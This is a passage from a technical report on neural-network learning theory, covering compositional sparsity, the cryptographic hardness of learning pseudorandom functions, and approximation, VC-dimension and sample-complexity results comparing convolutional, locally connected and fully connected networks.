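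The learner still has to find a circuit that fits the examples, and there are far too many circuits to try one by one. Cryptography gives strong reason to think that no general shortcut exists. A pseudorandom function is a family of functions $F_k(x)$, one for each secret key $k$. Anyone who has the key can compute $F_k$ in polynomial time. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the function's outputs from random bits, even on inputs it chooses. Such families exist if one-way functions do (Goldreich et al., 1986).

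An algorithm that learned $F_k$ from examples would correctly predict its value on new inputs noticeably more than half the time. No algorithm can do this for a random function, so the learner could be used to tell $F_k$ from a random function, which contradicts the definition. Yet every $F_k$ has a sparse network of polynomial size. With 128-bit keys, the family has at most $2^{128}$ members, so about 4,600 examples are enough for the same guarantee as above, but no known method can find a key that fits them in a feasible time.

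Even knowing the circuit's complete graph would not help, because the key can be encoded as constants. The connections are then the same for every key, and only some biases differ. Poggio and Fraser suggest that discovering the graph is perhaps the main challenge in machine learning, and they conjecture that training succeeds once the network has the right graph. If pseudorandom functions exist, this conjecture is false for some efficiently computable targets, so it needs an extra assumption.

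The theorem thus supports the conclusion that some sparse network of polynomial size approximates the target. It doesn't show that any algorithm can find this network from examples. Danhofer and colleagues accept this, writing that compositional sparsity is necessary for efficient representation but "not sufficient for efficient learnability" without further assumptions.

A target also has many graphs, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing among them. For the parity of eight bits, there are 135,135 ways to arrange the inputs in a binary tree, and all of them work. For other targets, some arrangements don't work, and Poggio (2025), in *Compositional sparsity and learnability*, describes selecting a "good" decomposition as difficult. Which decomposition a trained network ends up with is an open question, according to Danhofer and colleagues.

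### A property that every practical target has

Danhofer and colleagues argue that deep networks succeed because they exploit compositional sparsity. But all efficiently computable functions have this property, so it can't by itself explain why networks learn to recognise cars but fail to learn pseudorandom functions. It also can't explain why a convolutional network does better than a fully connected one on the same images, since the target function is the same for both.

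Compositional sparsity in this sense doesn't distinguish sparse networks from dense ones. A unit with 1,000 inputs multiplies 1,000 pairs of numbers and adds up the products, which takes about 2,000 nodes with at most two inputs each. Any fully connected network of polynomial size therefore computes a compositionally sparse function, even if it was trained on random labels. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, draws the same consequence for AI models in general and takes it as a sign of the theory's wide scope. But this breadth also makes the theory less informative about which networks to build. The theorem limits the fan-in of each node, while capacity depends on the total number of free weights, which the theorem bounds only by a polynomial. For example, a program that takes $d^3$ steps on $d = 1{,}024$ input bits leads to about 30 billion gates.

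Explaining differences between networks requires narrower assumptions, such as that nearby pixels combine first or that the constituent functions are smooth. Danhofer and colleagues consider two such alternatives. Under the manifold hypothesis, the inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface, so the target has the form $h(g(x))$, where $g$ reduces $d$ variables to a few coordinates. They object that real data often depart from the ideal assumptions and that nobody knows whether an algorithm can learn $g$ efficiently in general. In the multi-index model, the target is $g(Lx)$, where the matrix $L$ reduces the input to a few weighted sums. They object that most theorems about this model cover only networks with two or three layers and unusual training methods.

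These are reasonable objections, but the one about learning $g$ applies equally to compositional sparsity, because nobody knows how to find the right graph efficiently in general. The alternatives are also easier to test by experiment, because they could be false for a given task. Danhofer and colleagues themselves allow that the manifold hypothesis and compositional sparsity may be complementary.

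### Learning from intermediate steps

Proponents mainly reply to the hardness result by arguing that practical learning problems have more structure than the worst case. Danhofer and colleagues point to several classes of functions that are easier to learn. One consists of polynomials with at most $s$ terms in $d$ Boolean variables, for which on the order of $s^2d$ examples are enough. With 10 terms, 1,024 variables and constants set to one, that is about 100,000 examples, though the bound does not cover computing time.

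They also note that training data can include the output of every gate as well as the inputs and final answers. The learner can then fit each gate separately. An XOR gate has only four possible input pairs, and with random bits all four appear after about eight examples on average. Building on a theorem by Malach, Poggio states that every efficiently computable function has a dataset of step-by-step computations from which a simple next-token predictor can learn it in polynomial time. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps, works for this reason.

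This is consistent with the hardness of pseudorandom functions, because a record of every gate's output would reveal the key. But whoever prepares such a dataset must already have a procedure for computing the target. The theorem therefore explains how a network could learn a known procedure from worked examples. It doesn't cover learning from labelled images, where the data contain only the input and the answer.

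In the 2026 memo, Poggio claims that compositional sparsity also explains why training is tractable, because the number of parameters is not exponential. But the same is true of networks that compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient algorithm can learn. The memo's theorem on learning the constituent functions again requires data that expose the individual steps. Poggio adds that gradient descent often needs a dense, highly overparameterised network to find the sparse solution. If so, deleting connections before training could make the solution harder to find, even when the remaining connections can represent it.

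The memo also predicts that if each constituent function takes $k$ inputs, it should be possible to prune the feed-forward layers of transformers, the networks behind current language models, to about $k$ weights per unit, up to logarithmic factors, with little loss of accuracy. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which guarantees only that some sparse network exists, perhaps with far more units and layers than the trained one. For example, a unit that adds 1,000 equally important inputs computes a composition of two-input additions, but pruning it to a few weights would ruin its output. A failure to prune transformers this way would therefore not refute the theorem, though we would learn something about trained transformers if the pruning succeeded.

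Poggio and Gabrieli (2026), in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, give compositional sparsity the smaller role of explaining why targets are learnable "in principle". A second principle, genericity, is meant to explain why gradient descent succeeds. A generic target has substantial low-order components, such as linear terms, which provide a gradient signal early in training. The parity of eight random bits has none, since any seven bits give no information about the answer. Poggio and Gabrieli call genericity "more conjectural", although the prologue to Poggio's draft lectures, two months later, describes both principles as "logical inevitabilities". Parity and pseudorandom functions are also compositionally sparse, so an explanation of why training works would have to rest mainly on genericity or a similar condition.

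## What convolutional networks can approximate

Compositional sparsity does not determine which connections a network should have. In a convolutional network, the designer chooses them before seeing any data. Such networks can still approximate every continuous function if they are deep enough. Most of the proofs construct a convolutional network that reproduces a fully connected one, so they show that convolution loses little approximation power without establishing that it has any advantage.

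### Convolution as a matrix

Convolution slides a short list of weights, the filter, along a signal. If the filter is $(w_0,\dots,w_s)$ and the signal is $(x_1,\dots,x_D)$, output $i$ is $\sum_k w_{i-k}x_k$, where weights outside the filter count as zero. For three filter weights and four inputs, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} w_0&0&0&0\\ w_1&w_0&0&0\\ w_2&w_1&w_0&0\\ 0&w_2&w_1&w_0\\ 0&0&w_2&w_1\\ 0&0&0&w_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

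This matrix has the banded Toeplitz form from the start of the report, with 24 entries, 12 connections and 3 free weights. The output is longer than the input because the filter may overlap the ends of the signal, where missing values count as zero (zero-padding).

### Building long filters from short ones

*Universality of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhou, 2018) proves that ReLU networks with a single filter per layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, if each filter has at least three weights and the network is deep enough.

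A fully connected network with one hidden layer can already do this. Its units compute inner products $a\cdot x$ with arbitrary weight vectors $a$, so a convolutional network only has to reproduce these inner products. One long filter can compute them all. For example, take two inputs and two units with weight vectors $(a_1,a_2)$ and $(b_1,b_2)$. The filter $(a_2,a_1,b_2,b_1)$ produces the outputs

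$$a_2x_1,\quad a_1x_1+a_2x_2,\quad b_2x_1+a_1x_2,\quad b_1x_1+b_2x_2,\quad b_1x_2.$$

The second and fourth outputs are the two inner products. With $d$ inputs, the inner products appear at every $d$th position.

A chain of short filters can replace the long one. Write a filter as the polynomial $w_0+w_1z+\dots+w_sz^s$. Applying two filters in turn multiplies their polynomials, and every real polynomial is a product of real factors of degree 1 and 2. Any filter is therefore a chain of filters with at most three weights each. For example, the filter $(1,0,0,0,1)$ adds values that are four positions apart. Since

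$$1+z^4=(1+\sqrt2\,z+z^2)(1-\sqrt2\,z+z^2),$$

the filters $(1,\sqrt2,1)$ and $(1,-\sqrt2,1)$ do the same in two steps. Filters with two weights are not enough, because $1+z^2$ has no real factors of degree 1. In general, a filter of degree $M$ is a chain of at most $\lceil M/(s-1)\rceil$ filters of degree $s$.

The ReLUs between the layers must not change this computation. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so Zhou adds biases large enough to keep every intermediate value positive. The biases of the last layer remove these offsets, give each hidden unit its own threshold and set the unwanted positions to zero.

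The resulting networks are very deep. Imitating 100 hidden units on 1,024 inputs with three-weight filters takes about 100,000 layers.

### The approximation rate and its smoothness condition

Zhou also bounds the error for a target $f$ with $r$ square-integrable derivatives, where $r>2+d/2$. If the network has $J\ge2d/(s-1)$ layers, the error is at most

$$c\,\|f\|\,\sqrt{\log J}\;J^{-1/2-1/d},$$

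where $\|f\|$ measures the size of $f$ and its derivatives and $c$ is an absolute constant. The network has $(5s+2)J+2d-2s-1$ free weights. With 1,024 inputs, three-weight filters and 2,048 layers, that is 26,619 free weights, and the error is at most about $0.06\,c\,\|f\|$. Of these weights, 10,240 are not shared, because each of the 5,120 positions in the last layer has its own bias and output weight.

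The smoothness condition explains the mild dependence on $d$ better than the power of deep convolutional networks, which is Zhou's explanation. With 1,024 inputs, the target needs at least 515 derivatives, and $\|f\|$ can be very large because it includes all of them. For functions this smooth, the general exponent $r/d$ is better than Zhou's, since it is above $1/2+2/d$ in every dimension. His proof takes its rate from a theorem on fully connected networks with one hidden layer. With three-weight filters, the convolutional network has about 12 times as many free weights as the fully connected network it imitates.

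*Theory of deep convolutional neural networks* (Zhou, 2020) extends the imitation to fully connected ReLU networks of any depth. After each imitated layer, downsampling keeps only the positions that hold the inner products. The convolutional network computes exactly the same function with at most 8 times as many free weights, a factor that Zhou admits "seems too large to support the use of DCNNs" (deep convolutional networks). With three-weight filters, imitating one layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs can take 999,999 convolutional layers.

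Because the class of convolutional networks in the theorem contains every fully connected network an eighth of its size, it has at least the capacity of those smaller networks. Convolution therefore doesn't lower capacity much for a given number of free weights. It helps only with targets that need fewer free weights.

The factorisation fails for images because a filter on a grid corresponds to a polynomial in two variables, and, as Zhou notes in the survey *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, such polynomials have no comparable factorisation. For example, $1+y^4+z^4$ has no factors of lower degree, so no chain of smaller single filters equals the 5 by 5 filter with ones in three corners and zeros elsewhere. Networks can still represent such filters by applying several filters in each layer, because every 5 by 5 filter is a sum of products of 3 by 3 filters.

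### Depth, channels and downsampling

Practical networks have far fewer layers than these constructions. *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Wang and Wu, 2023) explains how they can still approximate functions. The networks it studies use filters that have two weights and move two positions at a time, so each layer halves the number of positions. Each layer also has several channels, so it stores several values at every position. Each channel has its own filters and reads two neighbouring positions in all channels of the layer below.

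For an input with $4d$ variables, where $d$ is a power of two, Wang and Wu prove that $\log_2(4d)$ layers are enough to approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, if the last layer can have as many channels as needed. For 1,024 variables, this is 10 layers.

The first nine of these layers only rearrange the input. The first layer stores both $\sigma(x)$ and $\sigma(-x)$ for every input $x$, which loses no information because $x=\sigma(x)-\sigma(-x)$. Each later layer halves the number of positions and doubles the number of channels. After nine layers, two positions remain, with 1,024 channels each, so each unit in the tenth layer receives the whole input through 2,048 weights. The tenth layer is in effect fully connected and does all the approximating, since a weighted sum of its units can imitate any network with one hidden layer.

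With one layer fewer, the network is no longer universal. Each unit depends on at most $2d$ neighbouring inputs, so no unit depends on both $x_1$ and $x_{2d+1}$. Wang and Wu show that the network's error on the product $x_1x_{2d+1}$, for inputs between 0 and 1, is at least 1/8, regardless of its activation functions and number of channels. The earlier argument about opposite corner pixels raises this bound to 1/4. No higher bound is possible, because $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_{2d+1}-\tfrac14$ is within 1/4 of the product everywhere and can be computed without a unit that depends on both inputs.

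Without downsampling, each two-weight layer widens a unit's receptive field by only one position, so no unit can depend on both $x_1$ and $x_{4d}$ before layer $4d-1$. For 1,024 inputs, this requires 1,023 layers, compared with 10 with downsampling. A network with fewer than $4d-1$ layers again has an error of at least 1/8 on $x_1x_{4d}$.

Downsampling needs multiple channels, because otherwise it discards information. With one channel per layer, Wang and Wu's network is a binary tree that uses each input once, and no such tree can compute even $xyz+x+y+z$.

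### Selecting distant inputs

If the target depends on only a few inputs, the network doesn't have to pass all of them to the final layer. Wang and Wu show how it can select one input with very few weights. Suppose there are eight inputs and we want $x_4$. The binary form of $4-1=3$ is 011. Each layer corresponds to one digit, starting from the right. Its filter is $(0,1)$ if the digit is 1, which keeps the second value of every pair, and $(1,0)$ if the digit is 0, which keeps the first.

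| Layer | Binary digit | Filter | Values after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | $x_2,\;x_4,\;x_6,\;x_8$ |
| 2 | 1 | (0, 1) | $x_4,\;x_8$ |
| 3 | 0 | (1, 0) | $x_4$ |

Identifying one of 1,024 inputs takes ten binary digits, and each of ten layers provides one. All positions in a layer can share a filter because they all choose the first of their two inputs or all choose the second.

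To select $k$ inputs, the network uses one channel for each. Every channel can take input from all $k$ channels in the layer below at two positions, so a layer has $2k^2$ free weights, and the total is of order $k^2\log d$. This count includes the weights between different channels, although the construction sets them to zero. Selecting 2 of 1,024 inputs takes 76 free weights, compared with 2,048 for a fully connected layer with two units.

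ReLU networks need $2k$ channels in order to store positive and negative parts separately. In the last layer, each channel computes a hidden unit that depends only on the selected inputs. For example, the product $x_1x_{1024}$ equals

$$\tfrac14\big((x_1+x_{1024})^2-(x_1-x_{1024})^2\big).$$

For inputs between 0 and 1, 50 ReLU units can approximate each square with straight pieces, keeping the total error to at most 0.0001. The network has 1,300 free weights, whereas a fully connected network with the same 100 hidden units has 102,600. Wang and Wu deduce that about $\log^2d$ examples, up to smaller factors, are enough to learn targets of this kind if the function of the selected inputs is regular enough.

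### Equivalence with fully connected networks

Petersen and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Equivalence of approximation by convolutional neural networks and fully-connected networks*, compare the two architectures in both directions. Their result requires several conditions:

- The convolution is periodic, so a filter that runs past one end of the signal continues at the other. Zero-padding is not allowed.
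- The network has no pooling (merging of neighbouring positions).
- The output has one value, or one set of channels, for every position.
- Filters in the first layer may be as long as the input.

Under these conditions, shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. This property is called translation equivariance, and the theorem covers only targets that have it.

The output of an equivariant function at one position determines its outputs at all the others, because each of those equals the output at the first position for a shifted input. Suppose a fully connected network with $W$ weights approximates the output at the first position. A convolutional network can use the weight vector of each first-layer unit, in reverse order, as a filter. This filter computes the unit's weighted sum at the first position and the same sum for shifted inputs at the other positions. The later layers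 apply the fully connected network's weights at each position separately. The convolutional network thus runs the fully connected network on every shift of the input, with at most $2W$ free weights.

A convolutional network is a fully connected network in which many weights are zero or equal. If it has $N$ positions and $W$ free weights, the fully connected form has at most $N^2W$ nonzero weights.

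For a fixed input size, the number of weights needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ therefore grows at the same rate for both architectures. If the first output has smoothness $\alpha$ in $N$ variables, this number grows as $\varepsilon^{-N/\alpha}$, up to logarithmic factors and under a condition on how precisely the weights are stored. Translation equivariance alone does not avoid the curse of dimensionality.

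The constants are less conclusive. For a 32 by 32 image, $N^2$ is about a million, so the theorem allows convolution to save a large factor. If every filter is 3 by 3, the same calculation gives a factor of at most $9\times1{,}024=9{,}216$. The theorem also doesn't show that local filters are enough, since the filters in its first layer can cover the whole image. Results on chains of short filters partly fill this gap. *Approximation Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bao, Li and colleagues) shows that networks with several channels and filters of three weights can reproduce any fully connected hidden layer on a one-dimensional signal.

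### Minimax rates for learning

If convolutional networks approximate smooth functions as well as fully connected ones do, they should also learn them as fast. Their depth makes this hard to prove. A common bound on metric entropy is roughly the number of free weights times the number of layers $L$. With a fixed number of channels, the number of free weights is proportional to $L$, so the bound grows like $L^2$. If the approximation error is $L^{-\alpha/d}$, balancing $L^2/n$ against $L^{-2\alpha/d}$ gives a squared error of $n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+d)}$. Tang found that carelessly converting sparse networks to fully connected ones gives the same suboptimal rate.

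Yang, Feng and Zhou (2024), in *On the rates of convergence for learning with convolutional neural networks*, remove the extra factor of $L$ by limiting the weights. For each layer, they add up the absolute values of the weights and bias of every unit and take the largest sum, or 1 if that is larger. They multiply these numbers over all layers, and then by the sum of the absolute output weights. The product limits how far a small change in one weight can spread through the network. If it is at most $M$, a network with $J$ channels and $W$ free weights has metric entropy at most

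$$W\log\frac{3dJLM^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

When $M$ grows no faster than a power of $L$, this is of order $L\log(L/\varepsilon)$.

Convolutional networks can still approximate well when their weights are limited. For targets with smoothness $\alpha<(d+3)/2$, networks with six channels reach an error of order $L^{-\alpha/d}$ with a weight limit $M$ of order $L^{(3d+3-2\alpha)/(2d)}$. Here too, the proof constructs a network that imitates one with a single hidden layer. With three-weight filters, each hidden unit takes about $d/2$ layers.

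For regression, balancing the two errors gives an expected squared error of order

$$\left(\frac{\log^3n}{n}\right)^{2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)},$$

which is the minimax rate up to logarithms. For a Lipschitz function of two variables, a million examples and constants set to one, it is 0.001 without the logarithms and 0.05 with them. For targets with $\alpha>(d+3)/2$, Yang and colleagues prove the rate $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$, up to logarithms, which does not improve as the target becomes smoother.

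In *Approximation and Non-parametric Estimation of ResNet-type Convolutional Neural Networks*, Oono and Suzuki (2019) had already proved that convolutional networks with residual blocks, groups of layers that add their input to their output, can reach the minimax rate. Their theorem requires either blocks that become deeper as the data grow or a suitable pattern of weights fixed at zero, while the result of Yang and colleagues requires neither.

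In binary classification, the rate also depends on how often the labels are nearly random. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ has label 1, and suppose that the probability of $|2\eta(x)-1|\le t$ is at most a constant times $t^q$. A larger $q$ means fewer ambiguous inputs. Yang and colleagues train with the hinge loss $\max(1-yf(x),0)$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $f(x)$ is the network's output, cut off at $\pm1$. If $\eta$ has smoothness $\alpha<(d+3)/2$, the error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by at most a constant times

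$$\left(\frac{\log^2n}{n}\right)^{(q+1)\alpha/((q+2)\alpha+d)}.$$

This rate is minimax up to logarithms. With $d=2$, $\alpha=1$ and a million examples, the excess is about 0.03 for $q=0$ and 0.004 for $q=1$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Kim and co-authors earlier proved a similar result for networks with few nonzero weights in unknown positions. Convolutional networks reach the rate without requiring a search for these positions.

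Yang and colleagues also cover the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$, which measures the accuracy of predicted probabilities as well as labels. The error rate now also depends on how common inputs with almost certain labels are. If the probabilities of $\eta(x)\le t$ and of $1-\eta(x)\le t$ are at most a constant times $t^\beta$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the excess logistic risk is of order $n^{-(1+\beta)\alpha/((1+\beta)\alpha+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors. This matches an earlier result for fully connected networks and is optimal in at least some cases.

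All of these rates get worse with $d$ in the same way as those for fully connected networks, so convolution does not change the exponent.

### Targets that favour convolution

Convolutional networks have an advantage over fully connected networks only for targets that they can approximate with fewer free weights. The survey *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) reports that deep convolutional networks exploit the structure of ridge and radial functions to reach approximation rates comparable to those for functions of one variable. Fully connected networks with more than one hidden layer can also do this for both kinds of function.

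A ridge function has the form $g(\xi\cdot x)$, where $\xi$ is an unknown vector and $g$ is an unknown function of one variable. In the 2020 paper, Zhou computes $\xi\cdot x$ with a chain of short filters and then approximates $g$ in one more layer. If $g$ has slope at most 1 and both $x$ and $\xi$ have length at most 1, the network needs at most $8d+4/\varepsilon$ free weights to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For 1,024 inputs and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 8,592 weights. A fully connected network can instead compute $\xi\cdot x$ with a single unit in its first layer and approximate $g$ in its second. If it uses 403 units for $g$, as Zhou's construction does, it has about 2,200 free weights.

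Zhou compares his count with the much larger number of weights in a construction for all smooth functions, but notes that a worst case over all smooth functions doesn't show how many weights fully connected networks need for ridge functions. He conjectures that convolutional networks approximate some classes of functions faster.

Zhou's survey reports a theorem by Mao, Shi and Zhou on approximating radial functions. If the target has slope at most 1 on the unit ball, a convolutional network followed by one fully connected layer needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ free weights, while a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)}$.

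This gain comes from depth, as it does for the tree networks of Chui, Lin and Zhou. A radial function with bounded slope in $x$ can behave like a square root in $|x|^2$, so it corresponds to smoothness 1/2 in the theorem on trees. That theorem also gives $\varepsilon^{-2}$ weights, without convolution.

Bao and colleagues study targets that suit weight sharing better, namely compositions in which every node at a given level applies the same function to its own group of $r$ values. A convolutional network needs only one block of weights per level, however many nodes the level has. Suppose that approximating a function of $r$ variables to accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes $r^2/\varepsilon$ hidden units, with all constants set to one. For a binary tree with 1,024 inputs and an overall accuracy of 0.1, each block must be accurate to 0.01, because the errors of the ten levels add up.

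| Network | Free weights |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 11 billion |
| One block per node, no sharing | 818,400 |
| One block per level, shared | 8,000 |

Most of the difference between the first and last rows comes from following the target's graph, and weight sharing gives a further reduction by a factor of about 100. Bao and colleagues compare only upper bounds, so their theorem doesn't prove that a fully connected network needs more weights than the convolutional one.

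Sharing weights provably reduces the number of free weights needed for some targets. If a target depends on all 1,024 pixels of an image, a network without shared weights needs at least one nonzero weight for each pixel. Two shared filters can compute one such target, total contrast, with 18 free weights. But for a fixed image size, Petersen and Voigtlaender's bound limits the saving to a constant factor, so in their setting convolution cannot improve the exponent of $\varepsilon$. Zhou's conjecture remains open for networks that become wider with depth, because the number of connections per free weight then grows as well.

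## Locality and weight sharing as separate sources of savings

Convolution reduces a network's approximation power only slightly, so its main advantage must be that the network needs less data. A locally connected network keeps the locality of convolution but gives every position its own weights. Comparing it with convolutional and fully connected networks shows how much locality and weight sharing each reduce the amount of data needed.

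### Capacity with shared weights

*On the VC dimension of deep group convolutional neural networks* (Sepliarskaia, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2024) bounds the VC dimension of ReLU networks that apply the same filters at $r$ positions, such as the pixels of an image, and sum the results at the end. The theorem also covers group convolution, which moves a filter by other transformations, such as rotations.

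Let $V$ be the largest VC dimension of any network with at most $W$ weights and $L$ layers and no weight sharing. If a network instead shares its $W$ free weights over $r$ positions, the largest VC dimension lies between

$$c\,(V+W\log r)\quad\text{and}\quad C\,(V+LW\log r),$$

provided that $L$ is small compared with $W$.

For a given number of free weights, sharing doesn't lower capacity and may raise it slightly. If every position in an image holds the same list of values, a network whose filters read one position at a time does the same calculation $r$ times, and its output is $r$ times that of an ordinary network with the same weights. It can therefore label such images in as many ways as the ordinary network can.

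The term in $\log r$ comes from the method used to prove Bartlett and colleagues' VC bound, which counts the sign combinations of polynomials in the weights. Sharing multiplies the number of polynomials by $r$, because each unit occurs at $r$ positions, but leaves the number of variables at $W$. The number of polynomials affects the bound only through its logarithm.

For example, a network for 32 by 32 greyscale images with three layers, ten channels per layer and 3 by 3 filters has 1,920 free weights. The explicit upper bound of Sepliarskaia and colleagues on its VC dimension is about 235,000. Setting $r=1$ in the formula gives 113,000, so for a fixed number of free weights, sharing over 1,024 positions roughly doubles the bound. With separate weights at every position, the network would have about 2 million free weights and a bound of about 120 million. Sharing thus lowers the bound by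 a factor of about 500, only because it reduces the number of free weights.

Kumar and Deb (2026), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Categorical Markov Random Fields via Discrete Diffusions*, find that the number of shared weights also governs how fast a network learns to generate sequences of symbols. They assume that the probability of a sequence is a product of factors, each involving at most $k$ of its $N$ symbols. With $S$ possible symbols, a table of all sequences has $S^N$ entries, but a table for one factor has at most $S^k$. Their network stores each factor once and reuses it wherever needed. With $n$ training samples, its error falls like $S^k/n$ instead of $S^N/n$, up to logarithms and powers of $N$. In their experiments with 32 symbols, networks with shared weights were more accurate than a fully connected one, though the fully connected network caught up on short sequences when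 given more data.

### Where counting free weights fails

The $\log r$ term matters most when a network has very few free weights. Petersen and Sepliarskaia (2022), in *VC dimensions of group convolutional neural networks*, study an extreme case in which the filter is fixed and training sets only two biases. If $u_g$ is the filter's response at position $g$, the label is the sign of

$$\sum_g\sigma(u_g+c_1)+c_2.$$

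Moving the image does not change this sum, so the classifier is invariant. For a suitable filter, the VC dimension grows with $r$, even though having more positions forces the classifier to give more images the same label.

For one image, the sum over positions is a piecewise linear function of $c_1$ with at most $r$ kinks, one for each position where the unit switches on. The kinks of $m$ images together divide the possible values of $c_1$ into at most $mr+1$ intervals. Within each interval the sums are $m$ straight lines, and changing $c_2$ can separate them in only about $m^2/2$ ways. All $2^m$ labellings are therefore possible only if

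$$m-3\log_2(m+1)\le\log_2r.$$

With 1,024 positions, the VC dimension is at most 23. Petersen and Sepliarskaia also construct filters with a VC dimension of at least $\log_2r-2\log_2\log_2r-4$, or at least 8 for a million positions. An infinite group, such as rotations by every angle, allows an arbitrarily large VC dimension with the same two free weights. The earlier classifiers based on $\sin(wx)$ are similar. For ordinary images the effect is small, because doubling the number of pixels raises the bound by only about one.

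Max pooling gives a different kind of counterexample. Networks with many filters can have high capacity even though max pooling keeps only each filter's largest response over all positions. Brutzkus and Globerson (2020), in *An Optimization and Generalization Analysis for Max-Pooling Networks*, consider images in which one patch contains a pattern that determines the class and the other patches contain irrelevant patterns. When each patch has $q$ values and each image has $q/2$ patches, networks with one layer of filters, max pooling and a weighted sum have a VC dimension of at least $2^{q/2-1}$.

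This is consistent with the weight count, because the construction uses $2^{q/2}$ filters. With $q=20$, the VC dimension is at least 512 and the network has 1,024 filters and 21,504 free weights. But the result means some networks of this kind fit the training data perfectly and still fail on new images unless the number of examples grows exponentially with $q$.

Gradient descent doesn't converge to these networks. Brutzkus and Globerson start from small random filters and train them before the output weights. With more than $8q^3$ filters, or 64,000 in the example, training reaches zero loss. It needs on the order of $q$ examples, and this number doesn't grow as more filters are added. Training the filters separates the two classes by a wide margin, which limits the error on new images. So VC dimension alone doesn't determine how much data an architecture needs.

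### Symmetries of the training algorithm

A fully connected network can compute any function that a convolutional one can, so a training algorithm that only chose weights that reproduce a convolutional network would need no more data than one that trains the convolutional network itself. Any proof that fully connected networks need more data must therefore restrict which training algorithms it covers.

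*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) uses a symmetry of stochastic gradient descent. Suppose we rotate all the training and test inputs and apply the same rotation to the initial weight vectors of the first layer. Every weighted sum in the first layer stays the same. The gradient for a first-layer unit is a combination of the inputs, so it rotates too, and the two training runs correspond at every step. If the initial weights are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, rotating them does not change their distribution, so the algorithm does equally well, on average, on the original data and on any rotated version.

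This makes some simple tasks hard. For example, suppose each input has $d$ entries, all zero except one, which is 1 or −1 and equals the label. With fewer than $d/2$ training examples, a new input is at right angles to all of them at least half the time. Because of the rotational symmetry, the prediction can depend only on the angles and lengths of the inputs, so the network can only guess in these cases, and its error rate is at least 1/4. A convolutional network with one shared weight and a final sum can learn the task from one example, because it only has to learn the sign of this weight.

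In the main theorem, the inputs are $d$ independent standard normal variables, and the label is the sign of

$$\sum_{i\le d/2}x_i^2-\sum_{i>d/2}x_i^2.$$

Rotating the inputs does not change their distribution, so an algorithm with rotational symmetry that learns this target must also be able to learn every rotated version of it. The proof uses a subset of these versions described by $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac d2(\tfrac d2-1)$ independent numbers, which is about 131,000 for $d = 1{,}024$ inputs. Each label provides at most one bit, so telling the versions apart takes on the order of $d^2$ examples. The number of examples that a convolutional network needs does not depend on $d$, but its pooling regions in the proof coincide with the two halves of the input, so little remains to be learned.

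A related result for regression has explicit constants. The target is $\sum_i a_ix_i^2$ with unknown coefficients $a_i$. To bring the squared error down to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the average squared label, any algorithm with rotational symmetry needs at least

$$\frac{d(d+3)}2(1-\varepsilon)-1$$

examples in the worst case. With $d=1{,}024$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 473,000, whereas the convolutional network needs at most 1,024. This saving comes from locality. Each unit reads a single input, which leaves $d$ unknown output weights, and $d$ examples determine them. Giving each position its own filter would make no difference.

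The symmetry argument covers momentum and penalties on the squared weights, but not Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that scales the step for each weight separately. Adam has a weaker symmetry, under reordering of the inputs. Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap for algorithms with this symmetry. In their example, the task is to decide whether two bright pixels in an image are adjacent or one pixel apart. These algorithms need at least 103 examples to reach an average error of 1/4 on 1,024 pixels, while 7 examples are enough for a convolutional network to make no errors, with 95% probability.

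They also trained networks to decide which of two colour channels of a 32 by 32 image is stronger. Convolutional networks with 10 channels consistently did better than fully connected ones with thousands of units per layer, both on random noise and on photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. The photographs lack rotational symmetry, so the gap is not limited to inputs that have it, although the labels are still artificial.

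### Separating the two savings

Wang and Wu add locally connected networks to the comparison. Their inputs are again $d$ independent standard normal variables, and the target is

$$\frac4d\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d/4}(x_{2i-1}^2-x_{2i}^2)\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=d/4+1}^{d/2}(x_{2i-1}^2-x_{2i}^2)\Big),$$

cut off at a constant, with noise added to the labels. A network can compute this step by step from neighbouring pairs, and the first step is the same for every pair. The target therefore suits both locality and sharing.

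| Network | Examples needed, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least $d^2$ |
| Locally connected | at least $d$, at most $d\log^4d$ |
| Convolutional | at most $\log^2d$, up to smaller factors |

The lower bound for fully connected networks follows from rotational symmetry, as before. A locally connected network has a smaller symmetry. Each first-layer unit takes one pair of inputs, and its two weights have the same initial distribution. Swapping the inputs in any of the $d/2$ pairs, along with their weights, therefore leaves training unchanged on average, and each pair can be swapped separately. A swap reverses the sign of one difference in the target, so training must be able to learn a target with any pattern of signs. This requires on the order of $d$ examples because each noisy label provides limited information. The argument holds for both Adam and stochastic gradient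 descent.

In a convolutional network, all pairs share the same two weights, so the corresponding symmetry swaps every pair at once. This swap reverses the signs of both sums but leaves their product unchanged, so there are no other sign patterns to rule out.

The logarithmic factors matter at realistic input sizes. With constants set to one, $d\log^4d$ is about 2.4 million for 1,024 inputs, while $d^2$ is about 1 million, and the bounds separate locally connected from fully connected networks only above about 5,500 inputs. The upper bounds assume that training finds the minimum of a penalised empirical risk, whereas the lower bounds apply to gradient methods.

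### A signal in one patch

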